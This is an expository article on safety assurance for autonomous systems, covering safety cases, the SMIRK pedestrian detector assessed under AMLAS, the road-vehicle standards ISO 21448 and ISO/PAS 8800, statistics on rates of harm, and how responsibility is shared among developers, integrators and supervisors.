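# Safety assurance for autonomous systems: from the algorithm to the system of systems, and who is responsible for faults

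## Safety cases, systems of systems and the meanings of responsibility

Safety assurance means showing, with argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, cars and factory robots, which traditionally ran under human control or supervision. Autonomous systems can run without either. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomous railways, such as the Docklands Light Railway in London, are not new and have good safety records. But physical barriers keep people off their tracks, and a signalling system controls the traffic. Driverless cars, and robots that share a factory floor with workers, operate in far less orderly surroundings. Many also rely on machine learning, in which developers train a program on examples without fully specifying what it should do.

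An invented example from a quarry shows the difficulty on a small scale. A driverless truck that hauls rock enters an area where two people are repairing a crusher. The fleet server, which assigns the trucks their missions, sent it there because nobody had entered the repair on the server's map. Dust hangs over the track, and the truck's pedestrian detector misses one of the workers, who is crouching. A remote supervisor responsible for watching six trucks is busy steering another one out of a ditch. The truck detects the second worker late, brakes hard and stops two metres short.

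Nobody was harmed, but this was still an anomaly, meaning a departure from expected safe behaviour, whether or not it ends in harm. It could have originated at any of three levels. The first is the detector, a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from machine learning. An engineer would want to know how often it misses a crouching person in dust. The second is the complete machine, which also has brakes, a speed limit and a rule for poor visibility. A hauler that slowed down in dust might have been safe even with this detector. The third is the quarry as a whole, which is a system of systems. The missing map entry and the supervisor's divided attention become part of the analysis only at this level. Who was at fault depends on what "at fault" means and on what the engineers had undertaken to show before the hauler moved.

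### Hazards, operating domains and fallbacks

A hazard is a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. In the quarry, one hazard is a hauler moving towards a person too fast to stop in time. Engineers who follow *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, grade each hazard by the severity and probability of the mishap it could cause. The severity is "catastrophic" if the mishap could kill someone. If such a mishap is "remote", meaning unlikely but possible in the life of the machine, the risk level is "serious". If it is "improbable", with a probability generally below one in a million, the risk level is still "medium".

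Under the standard, a hazard comes off the scale only if it is eliminated, and training, warnings and protective equipment don't count as elimination. The standard also ranks the remedies: designers should first look for a design without the hazard, then change the design to reduce the risk, then add engineered safety devices, then warning devices, and rely on signs, procedures and training last. Telling a supervisor to watch six haulers falls in that last category.

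Hazards depend on where a machine works. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that presents different hazards in a retirement home than in a factory, even if it is physically the same. Engineers therefore define an operating domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which a system is designed to work autonomously. The hauler's domain might be the marked tracks of one quarry, when there is no ice and at most light dust.

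Machines sometimes leave their domains, for instance when the weather turns, and parts can fail even within them. A fallback is what the system or a person does to reduce risk when autonomous operation cannot continue. The obvious fallback for a hauler is to stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Baumgart and Punnekkat's *A Model-Based Approach to Document a System-of-Systems* describes a real quarry system, a Volvo Construction Equipment research project, that has such an emergency stop. When the site operator or the driver of an excavator or wheel loader presses a button, every autonomous hauler halts and engages its parking brake.

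The other fallback is a human supervisor, on board or remote, who is expected to watch, advise or take over. In the Volvo system, a remote operator who wants to drive a particular hauler must first request it from the fleet server. The server has to approve the request and release the machine from autonomous operation before the operator receives control. This is a sensible protection against conflicting commands from two controllers, but the steps take time that a person in front of a moving hauler may not have. McDermid and colleagues argue that handing control back to a human can be impracticable or even unethical, and that the developer then has to show that the machine can stay safe outside its domain without human help.

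### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Test reports alone are not a safety case, because someone still has to explain why they support that conclusion. A simplified fragment of the hauler's safety case could read as follows.

- Claim: the hauler is acceptably safe for carrying rock in this quarry.
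- Context: marked tracks, no ice, light dust, a fixed speed limit.
- Argument: take each identified hazard in turn and show that the design removes or controls it.
- Sub-claim: the hauler stops before it reaches a person on the track.
- Evidence: braking trials on dry and wet gravel, and detection tests with people standing, crouching and partly hidden.

Real safety cases run to hundreds of such lines, and engineers often draw them as diagrams, usually in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, maintains its definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims appear as rectangles called goals, the reasoning between them as parallelograms called strategies, and references to evidence as circles called solutions. Separate symbols hold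 context, assumptions and justifications. One type of arrow links a claim to whatever supports it and another links it to its context. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

The notation makes weak points easier to find. The fragment's hazard-by-hazard argument works only if the engineers have identified all credible hazards. In GSN the author can record this as an assumption, an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, and a reviewer can ask what justifies it. But the SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that the argument is true, and it recommends that reviewers actively argue against it.

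Before deployment, a safety case supports the decision whether to operate the system, often with a regulator's oversight. After an accident, as Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) explain in *What's my role?*, it serves in legal proceedings as a record of who had undertaken to control which risk. An engineer who assessed the risks diligently and followed good practice can cite it in their defence. This defence is less secure for machine learning, because there is still limited consensus on what good practice is.

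### Systems of systems

The fragment above covers one hauler, but not the server's map or the number of machines a supervisor watches. A quarry could therefore hold a sound safety case for every machine and still have the near miss.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 21841, *Systems and software engineering* (2019), defines a system of systems as a group of systems, or parts of systems, that together achieve something no member could achieve alone. Each independent system, called a constituent system, is useful by itself and has its own development, management, goals and resources. The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E uses a looser definition, in which a system of systems is a set of interdependent systems that are related or connected to provide a given capability. Any two machines that jointly deliver something would seem to meet this second definition.

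The ISO/IEC/IEEE wording is more useful for safety because it stresses independence, which is a large part of the difficulty. A hauler can drive under remote control without the fleet server, and a wheel loader can work without the hauler or the server. Their owners may buy and update them separately, and add or remove them while the site is running. Any of these changes can invalidate an assumption in someone else's safety case.

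The integrator is the organisation that combines the constituent systems and decides how they work together. It is easier to identify in some types of system of systems than in others, and ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish four types. A directed system of systems has a central purpose to which its members are normally subordinate, as the haulers are to the fleet server. An acknowledged one has a designated manager, but its members keep their own owners, funding and objectives, and changes require agreement. Members of a collaborative one take part more or less voluntarily. A virtual one has neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose, and the driverless cars of rival companies on a public road come close to this. It is reasonable to ask the quarry's integrator for a safety case that covers the whole site, but the public road may have no integrator to provide one.

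Combining systems can also create an emergent hazard, which arises from the interaction of constituent systems even when each meets its own specification. For example, every part would have met its specification if the hauler's detector was specified for light dust only, the server correctly followed the map it had, and site rules allowed the supervisor to leave five haulers unwatched while rescuing a sixth. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), gives a practical reason why such cases are missed: checking every possible path across the functions and data of several large systems takes more time and resources than projects have.

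### The operator in conventional standards

Much of the established practice for safety-related electronics concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on automatic protection responding correctly. IEC 61508 is the core standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Engineers identify the hazards, decide which safety functions must control them, and give each function an integrity level that determines how rigorously it must be developed and checked.

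The integrity level required of a component can depend on the human driver. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and the controllability rating assumes that a competent driver can react. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) explain in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* that taking credit for the driver generally lowers a component's integrity requirements. Without a driver, the autonomy has to do everything the engineers had relied on the driver to do. Their examples include pressing hard on the brake pedal when power assistance fails, keeping the vehicle straight after a tyre blows out, and stopping by starlight when the lights fail at speed.

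A company that fits an autonomy kit to another firm's vehicle may not have access to the original analysis, and so has to guess what those duties were. Koopman and colleagues advise such a company to analyse the vehicle's possible malfunctions afresh and to assume that defects already reported on comparable production vehicles will occur, such as a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the actual direction of travel.

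The conventional standard MIL-STD-882E instead requires more rigour as the possibility of intervention falls, partly because the Department of Defense considers that historical data cannot give the failure probability of a single software function. Its strictest control category covers software that acts on safety-significant hardware when nothing else has a predetermined way to detect a fault and intervene. Where a death is possible, the standard requires analysis of such software's requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. It does not require the code analysis if a separate control entity has to complete each command and redundant safeguards cover each hazardous condition. Increasing rigour in this way is right for autonomous systems, but it is of limited help with a learned component, whose behaviour comes mainly from its training data. For example,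 reading the code of the hauler's detector would not reveal that it misses crouching people.

Established safety methods fit autonomous systems poorly in other ways too. Baumgart and Punnekkat report that traditional development processes for earth-moving machinery concentrate on single, human-operated machines. According to the trade outlet NS Energy, functional safety is unsuitable for many mining processes because it does not adequately cover systems with several possible outcomes for the same input, including those that depend on human behaviour. McDermid and colleagues nevertheless hold that established principles, such as the search for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, though the methods need supplements. Removing the driver undermines a safety argument that still relies on one, but it can also have benefits. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024),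 in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, report that autonomous trucks have worked in surface mines for more than ten years with demonstrable reductions in collision risk.

### Four senses of responsibility

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in distinguishing four meanings of "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", all of which apply to the quarry.

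Role responsibility means having a duty, such as the supervisor's duty to watch the hauler or the site manager's duty to get repairs onto the server's map. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. The detector's miss and the missing map entry both helped to bring the hauler within two metres of a worker. Moral responsibility means owing an explanation for the outcome. The manager who gave one supervisor six haulers to watch owes the two workers an explanation of that decision. Legal responsibility means being liable for the outcome in law. If the hauler had struck someone, a court might have ordered the quarry company to pay compensation.

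Something can be responsible in one sense but not another. The hauler can have tasks and can be a cause, but Porter and colleagues exclude it from moral and legal responsibility because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. For causation, they suggest a test from legal theory, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. This test typically identifies many causes and does not rank them, so listing causes is only the first step in deciding who is to blame. Porter and colleagues call causal responsibility a necessary condition of legal liability. Ryan and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, note that a party can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the outcome. The two statements are compatible if the causal responsibility can belong to someone the party answers for, as an employer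 answers for an employee.

Roles can be badly designed. Porter and colleagues say that a duty should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. They give instantaneous human takeover of an autonomous vehicle as an example of an unrealistic duty. The quarry supervisor's role fails the last of these requirements, because rescuing one hauler meant neglecting five others.

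The supervisor of an autonomous system is the person nearest to the event when something goes wrong and the easiest to blame, and so risks becoming a liability sink, a person who absorbs the blame for machine outputs that he or she could not adequately understand or prevent. The opposite problem is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person or organisation can properly be held responsible. Developers can argue that a learned component is hard to predict and its operating domain hard to define, and so many people contribute to the system that no single contribution looks decisive. Ryan and colleagues discuss Munch's defence of such gaps, which notes that a gap at least spares individuals from unfair blame and that delegation can relieve people of burdensome decisions. They reject leaving the gaps alone, though their aim is not to punish. In their view, an organisation that never works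 out who was responsible for what cannot learn from its mistakes and leaves the next operator exposed to the same unfair blame.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on assurance and responsibility comes from several fields, and the different kinds are not interchangeable. Guidance and regulation set out what a developer should do and document, but compliance does not measure how often a machine errs. Engineering case studies, such as the hazard analysis of a working quarry, uncover hazards that nobody had listed, though they seldom show how common those hazards are elsewhere. An engineer can use an analytical model, such as a diagram that applies the four senses of responsibility to a planned system, to spot a missing or conflicting duty before anyone gets hurt, provided that the people who drew it knew how the work is actually done.

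Experiments can isolate a cause, such as the effect of a second task on how long a supervisor needs to take over, but their conditions are simpler than those of a night shift in a quarry. Accident investigators study real events in great detail, but they see only the cases that went wrong, and knowing how many did not requires operating records. Statutes and verdicts determine who must pay or face punishment in one jurisdiction. A court can decide this without establishing which engineering change would have prevented the harm.

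## Guidance and statistics for a single learned component

Developers rarely publish a complete safety case for a learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object on a collision course, a neural network examines the camera image and decides whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, the car brakes at full force. The researchers limited SMIRK to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this very small operating domain, the safety case needed 34 separate documents, data sets and other items.

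### Five principles written for conventional software

Engineers already had a settled idea of what a software safety argument should contain. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* sets out five principles drawn from existing standards and best practice, which Hawkins, Habli and Kelly regard as the core of any such argument in any industry. They are called "4+1" because the fifth governs how much effort to put into the other four. All five are difficult to apply to a detector like SMIRK's.

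The first principle is that the software's safety requirements address its contribution to the hazards of the whole system. Engineers can easily name the detector's contributions, since it can miss a pedestrian or report one who isn't there. Defining a pedestrian is harder, because nobody can list everything a person on a road might look like. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, treat a full specification as impossible but think a partial one is feasible, for instance one that describes people by a moving wire frame of the body. Monitoring during operation would then have to cover what the specification leaves out.

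The second principle is that the requirements keep their intent as engineers break them down into finer detail. For a learned component, the last step of that breakdown turns the requirements into a data set, and the people who label the images decide what the requirements mean. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. Drawing a box around a person is probably easier, but the way people label images can also affect a model's accuracy. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) reports a case in which three retinal specialists first labelled medical images by majority vote and then settled their disagreements by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors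 with the adjudicated labels.

The third principle is that the software satisfies its requirements. A detector's code reveals little about what it will miss, so verification has to rely mostly on testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider insufficient on its own. The network's own confidence scores help little. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, warn that a score such as "93% certain" usually lacks a sound statistical basis and that networks are often over-confident about inputs rare in training.

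The fourth principle is that engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software. In conventional software, they can look for a design error and correct it. A detector can miss a pedestrian without any such error, and retraining it to remove one kind of miss can introduce another. Molloy and McDermid call the result of a miss a hazardous internal system state, in which the car's model of its surroundings differs significantly from reality. The software that plans the car's path has no other model to check against, so it can work as designed and still steer the car into the pedestrian.

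The "+1" principle is that confidence in meeting the other four should match the software's contribution to risk. Conventional standards handle this with integrity levels, but learned components have no equivalent. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) list as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the criteria for data. A developer can therefore do twice the work without knowing how much more confidence is justified.

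### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's attempt to narrow these gaps. It attaches evidence and part of a safety argument to each step of building a model. It mainly covers offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before release. Developers are expected to repeat a stage whenever later results cast doubt on it.

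| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, system and component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness; results of validating them | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the component's safety requirements, and the model meets them |
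| 3. Data | Measurable requirements | Data requirements and their justification; separate data for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team obtained them | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Measurable requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The team developed the model adequately |
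| 5. Verification | The model; measurable requirements; verification data | Verification results and a record of the method | The model meets each requirement on data that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system requirements; descriptions of the system and environment | A log of expected errors or deployment assumptions; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the complete system |

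SMIRK's scoping stage drew on a hazard workshop. Participants rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated needless braking ("ghost braking") as potentially fatal and hardly controllable. The component therefore received two requirements: to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and to reject input that does not resemble the training data. The claim at this stage assumes that the system-level analysis produced the right requirements. AMLAS requires developers to write this assumption down, but the component's own safety case cannot confirm it.

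In the requirements stage, the team turned these sentences into numbers. The detector had to recognise pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy, miss no more than 7% of those within 50 m, and produce false detections in no more than 0.1% of images. It had to cope with people of different sizes and appearances, but only if they were upright, so the specification would not cover a worker crouching beside a quarry track.

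The 93% came from an example in the 2021 AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues validated it by experiment, which shows that the brake works with such a detector but not that the remaining risk is tolerable. Paterson and colleagues describe a better way to derive such a figure for a stop-sign detector. It starts with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver, and divides this by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance. The engineers then work out how many video frames of each sign the detector must get right, given the frame rate and how the car combines successive detections.

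In the data stage, engineers judge whether the data is relevant to the operating domain, complete in covering its variations, accurately labelled, and balanced between the classes and groups that matter. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the need for balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

SMIRK's team generated its images in the simulator by running 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, varying the speed, angle and distance. Each of the three data sets used different figures. A child and a construction worker, for instance, appeared only in the verification data. The simulator made labelling exact, but a simulated scene contains only what a script puts there. A real camera would see bins, dogs and road signs, any of which might fool the detector. Besides the human figures, SMIRK's scenes had cones,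 cubes and a few other shapes.

During the learning stage, the team trained YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, and recorded its choices. On the internal test data, the network produced false detections in 0.42% of images within 80 m, four times the limit. SMIRK also has a "safety cage", whose main part is a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. With the cage, false detections fell to 0.012%, while the share of images within 50 m with a missed pedestrian rose only from 0.28% to 0.31%.

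The results differed at the verification stage, when engineers from a firm that had not helped to build the model tested it on data held back for them. The cage again brought false detections within the limit, from 0.21% to 0.015%, but misses within 50 m rose from 0.18% to 3.2%. This was still below the 7% limit, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the detector met all its requirements.

In the published counts, the cage caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them concerned men. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker. The pedestrian figures all went through the same scenarios, so each accounts for roughly 29,000 of the images within 50 m that show a pedestrian. With the cage, the detector therefore missed the worker in nearly 9% of his images at close range, and it meets the 7% limit only on average. The limit on two or more misses in five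 consecutive images also differs, from 1% of cases in the specification to 3% in the results. The detector with its cage scored 2.3%, which meets only the looser limit. Outsiders can find such problems only when a team publishes its evidence as fully as this one did.

Evidence at this stage can come from mathematical proof as well as tests. For some networks, engineers can prove that a limited change to an image, such as a given amount of fog, will not alter the answer. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that these methods do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry, and that a small mathematical change to an image may not correspond to anything meaningful on a road.

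For the deployment stage, SMIRK's team tested the detector in the simulated car. They chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and braked too late to make any real difference. The car braked for the construction worker in all four scenarios where he appeared, so missing a person in some images does not necessarily mean missing that person altogether. The error log lists known weaknesses, such as partly hidden pedestrians and distant children. It also lists the second network's unreliability at close range, which led the team to switch that network off for objects less than 10 m away.

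The 2025 version of AMLAS covers the differences between the developer's computer and the car's in more detail. For example, a small onboard computer may store the network's numbers at lower precision, which can make the network less accurate. Engineers then have to repeat the verification on the hardware that will go into the car.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins observe that AMLAS clarifies what a developer needs to show but does not give detailed methods for showing it. AMLAS also depends on the component having a definable job. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, examine vision-language-action models, which combine perception, language and driving in a single model. An engineer applying AMLAS to one would struggle at the first stage, because there may be no separate pedestrian detector to which a requirement could be assigned. A passenger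 might also tell such a car to reverse when someone is standing behind it, so Yu and colleagues build their safety argument around rejecting dangerous instructions and carrying out safe ones, in situations such as overtaking and changing lanes. They applied the argument to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator.

### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. But a detector can miss a construction worker without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers the risk from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. It includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but not deliberate attacks.

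Borg and colleagues describe the process as a loop. Engineers specify the function, analyse its risks and accept those that are already reasonable. For the others, they look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into hazardous behaviour, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. Verification then tests the known hazardous scenarios, and validation searches for unknown ones and estimates how likely the car is to meet them. If the remaining risk is too high at any point, the engineers change the function, for example by restricting the speed, adding a sensor or retraining the network, and repeat the process.

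ISO 21448's search for unknown scenarios is the most useful addition to AMLAS, which concentrates on evidence about the model and its data. SMIRK's team first used ISO 21448 to derive the system requirements, then followed both processes together. They found the two compatible, and industry partners stressed that the team could still apply both after some informal prototyping.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the management of data sets, the assurance argument and monitoring after release. Under it, the manufacturer would have to address inadequate output from the trained network in SMIRK's detector, as well as programming errors and hardware faults. Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported. It does not supply a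 universal figure for how often a detector may miss someone, so the manufacturer still has to derive one.

### Illustration: from a triggering condition to a rate of harm

Suppose that a detector like SMIRK's goes into real cars, and that the engineers are worried about pedestrians who step into the road against low sun. They can estimate the resulting rate of harm by multiplying three quantities:

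rate of harm = rate of triggering conditions × probability of error given the trigger × probability that nothing else corrects the error

With invented numbers, a car meets such a pedestrian once in 100 hours of driving, or 0.01 times per hour. The detector fails to report the person in time in one encounter out of 10,000. The driver, or some other safeguard, fails to correct the error in one case out of ten. The result is

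0.01 per hour × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.0000001 per hour,

or one harmful event in 10 million hours. Without a driver or any other safeguard, the last probability would be 1 and the rate would rise tenfold, to one in a million hours.

The formula lets engineers start with the rate of harm that society tolerates for the whole car and work backwards to the error probability that the detector must achieve. The numbers are easy to get wrong, because the error probability refers to encounters and SMIRK's tests counted images. A car that takes ten images a second has many chances to notice someone, so missing a few would hardly matter if the misses were independent. In SMIRK's verification data, however, two or more misses in five consecutive images occurred about six times as often as independent misses would produce. The safety cage can make this worse, because once it has rejected an object it keeps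 rejecting it, whatever later images show.

The probability of correction has a similar problem, because it has to refer to the cases in which the detector has already failed. The low sun that blinds the camera may also blind the driver, and a driver who catches nine errors out of ten in ordinary light might catch only five out of ten in low sun. That alone would raise the rate of harm fivefold.

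A complete estimate also has to add up the rates for all triggering conditions, including fog, unusual clothing and people half hidden by parked cars. A condition that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, even if it harms many people. The total is therefore an estimate for known hazards only, which is why the search for unknown scenarios in ISO 21448 is important.

### Illustration: how many miles without a death

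An alternative is to skip the analysis, drive the car and count the harm. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile. The probability of driving T miles without a death is then e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the test must be long enough that a car with rate r would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a death. The shortest such test satisfies e^(−rT) = 0.05, which gives rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the car must drive about 3/r miles without a death.

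For a benchmark of one death per 100 million miles, roughly the order of magnitude for human drivers in the United States, the test takes about 300 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 60,000 miles a year would need five years. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Large commercial fleets can cover such distances, but their crash rates then come from cars already on the road, not from a test before release.

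The same arithmetic applies to smaller tests. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios. Even if these had been a random sample of real encounters, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%. The team instead chose them to cover combinations of conditions, so they are useful for finding faults but provide little evidence of how often SMIRK would fail in real encounters.

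Splitting the rate of harm into its parts makes it easier to demonstrate statistically. Directly demonstrating a rate of one harmful event in 10 million hours would take about 30 million hours of driving without such an event. Demonstrating an error probability below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, and engineers can stage these on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them. If the driver corrected all of 30 errors, that would support the figure of 0.1 for failed correction.

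However, the staged encounters have to resemble real ones, and if engineers establish each of the three quantities separately at 95% confidence, they can be sure of only 85% confidence in all three together. Simulators add further uncertainty. SMIRK's team gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature. They acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results, which they could not have discovered by running the same simulator for longer.

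### Software updates and changing conditions

Both calculations assume that the thing under test stays the same. Modern cars receive updates over the air, and Molloy and McDermid point out that a vehicle's behaviour may change overnight. If the fleet of 1,000 cars gets a newly trained detector every two months, each version accumulates only 10 million miles. Even without a single death, that is only enough to show a rate below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is thirty times the benchmark. The manufacturer could argue that evidence about the old version still applies to the new one. This argument can work for a conventional program if engineers can show which parts a change affects. It is much harder to make for a retrained network, because all the parameters may have changed, and the new version could detect better in fog but worse in low sun.

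An update also affects the separate parts of the rate of harm. The team must estimate a new error probability for the new detector, but it can rerun its staged encounters much faster than it can repeat 300 million miles. If developers see the results and adjust the model to them, they begin fitting the model to the test set. AMLAS requires verification data to stay separate from development for this reason, so a team that updates often will probably need a steady supply of fresh data.

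Changes in the world can raise the rate of harm even if the software stays the same. A car sold in a new city may meet pedestrians in low sun twice as often, which doubles the rate of harm from this condition. New kinds of clothing or scooters can make the detector less reliable, and drivers who have come to trust the system may correct fewer of its errors. An average over last year's miles would not show these changes if the new conditions were rare then.

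Paterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component's performance while it operates, so that the system can switch to another component or mode when necessary. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves still make sense. They mention a team that had followed AMLAS for an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Clinical use revealed that the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not identified. A monitor that counted only wrong classifications would have missed this hazard, and the team had to reconsider its hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues consider it an open question how to build monitors that keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

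### Duties towards the component, and duties nobody has yet

AMLAS describes activities more than job titles, but the activities imply a fairly clear division of duties. Whoever supplies the data has to meet the data requirements and disclose any compromise, such as using images from a different vehicle. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the images came from Germany but the car was meant for British roads, so someone had to remove the signs that do not exist in Britain. The model's developer has to record design decisions, keep the verification data out of training and report known errors. The verification team has to be independent of the developer.

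The integrator must give the developer correct safety requirements and an adequate description of the operating domain. Later, it must check that the sensors and hardware match what the developer assumed, and address the errors the developer reports. This process fails if information gets lost between companies, a problem that predates machine learning. Hawkins and Kelly (2012), in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, developed their guidance, mainly for defence projects, so that software suppliers would know exactly what information they must provide for the safety case of the whole platform.

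Companies have reasons to keep such duties vague. Borg and colleagues found SMIRK's industrial partners highly reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, even for software that runs only in a simulator. The project went ahead after the researchers removed most of the information about which partner contributed what. The published safety case therefore discloses an unusual amount about the detector but unusually little about who did the work. In a real car's safety case, which might later be needed in court, that omission would be a serious defect.

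Other duties are missing because they do not belong to the component. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input that domain experts or regulators must provide. It also does not specify who must withdraw a detector when the evidence for it no longer holds. The people who rated SMIRK's missed pedestrians as highly controllable assumed that a driver would be watching the road. Molloy and McDermid consider it neither reasonable nor ethical to expect this of a driver whose car keeps its lane automatically and allows other activities. The safety case for the complete vehicle has to address whether anyone will be watching and what the car does if nobody is. York has separate guidance for that safety case, called SACE.

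## Guidance and regulation for one complete autonomous system

The safety case for a complete machine has to show that its sensors, software, brakes and any supervisor together keep the risk acceptable. Two British guides cover this task. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022), usually called SCSC-153, lists objectives that the developer's evidence should meet. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), sets out a process for producing such evidence and arranging it into an argument. Developers of driverless vehicles also use UL 4600, an American standard from 2020. None of the three is law, but in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules that oblige car manufacturers to follow several of the same practices.

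### Computation, architecture and platform

SCSC-153 has three levels. "Computation" covers whatever turns an input into an output, including the software and chips. "Autonomy architecture" covers the parts that connect a computation to the machine and protect the machine from the computation's errors. The "platform" is normally the machine itself.

| Level | On the quarry hauler | Examples of objectives |
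|---|---|---|
| Computation | The pedestrian detector and the hardware it runs on | "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour"; "The algorithm is verified with an appropriate level of coverage" |
| Autonomy architecture | Sensor health checks, plausibility checks and back-up channels around the detector | "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated"; "Incorrect computation outputs are tolerated" |
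| Platform | The whole hauler in its surroundings | "Unavailability or unreliability of interacting items does not make the platform unsafe"; "Safety-related demands on people interacting with the platform are reasonable" |

Developers mostly try to prevent faults at the computation level, where the work overlaps with AMLAS. At the architecture level, they assume faults will happen anyway. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects even the best learned component to have an error density orders of magnitude higher than that of conventional safety-critical software, and describes three arrangements for coping with this. In the simplest, a conventionally written checker examines each output, and the computation runs again if the output is wrong. In the second, several computations run in parallel and a voter combines their answers. The third pairs the learned component with a conventional program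 that is always safe but performs poorly, and a switch selects which one controls the machine.

On the hauler, the conventional program might stop for anything the radar detects. Most of the assurance effort could then go into this program and the switch, both of which engineers know how to verify. But a hauler that spends much of its day under this program will deliver little, because it will stop for every loose rock.

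Unfamiliar inputs are hard to recognise. Rejecting any input with a feature outside its range in the training data can miss some of them because, as the club points out, large regions within those ranges may contain no training examples. For example, if the training images show only people standing in dust and people crouching in clear air, someone crouching in dust would pass the check, although the detector had never learned from such a case.

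The platform objectives concern what the machine should and should not do to the people and things around it. The hauler has to stay safe if the fleet server fails or sends wrong information. Developers also cannot make a system safe by giving people unreasonable tasks, which counts against having one supervisor watch six haulers. Misuse is another concern, but an operator who acts against the software is not always wrong. The club cites a fatal accident in which software blocked an aircraft's thrust reversers when it was already on the ground, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

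Developers may put less effort into an objective when less depends on it, but they are not allowed to drop it. They should also record which plausible techniques they left out and why. This flexibility makes the objectives usable for both a medical diagnosis program and a car, but it relies on words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", so every developer has to interpret these words and defend that interpretation.

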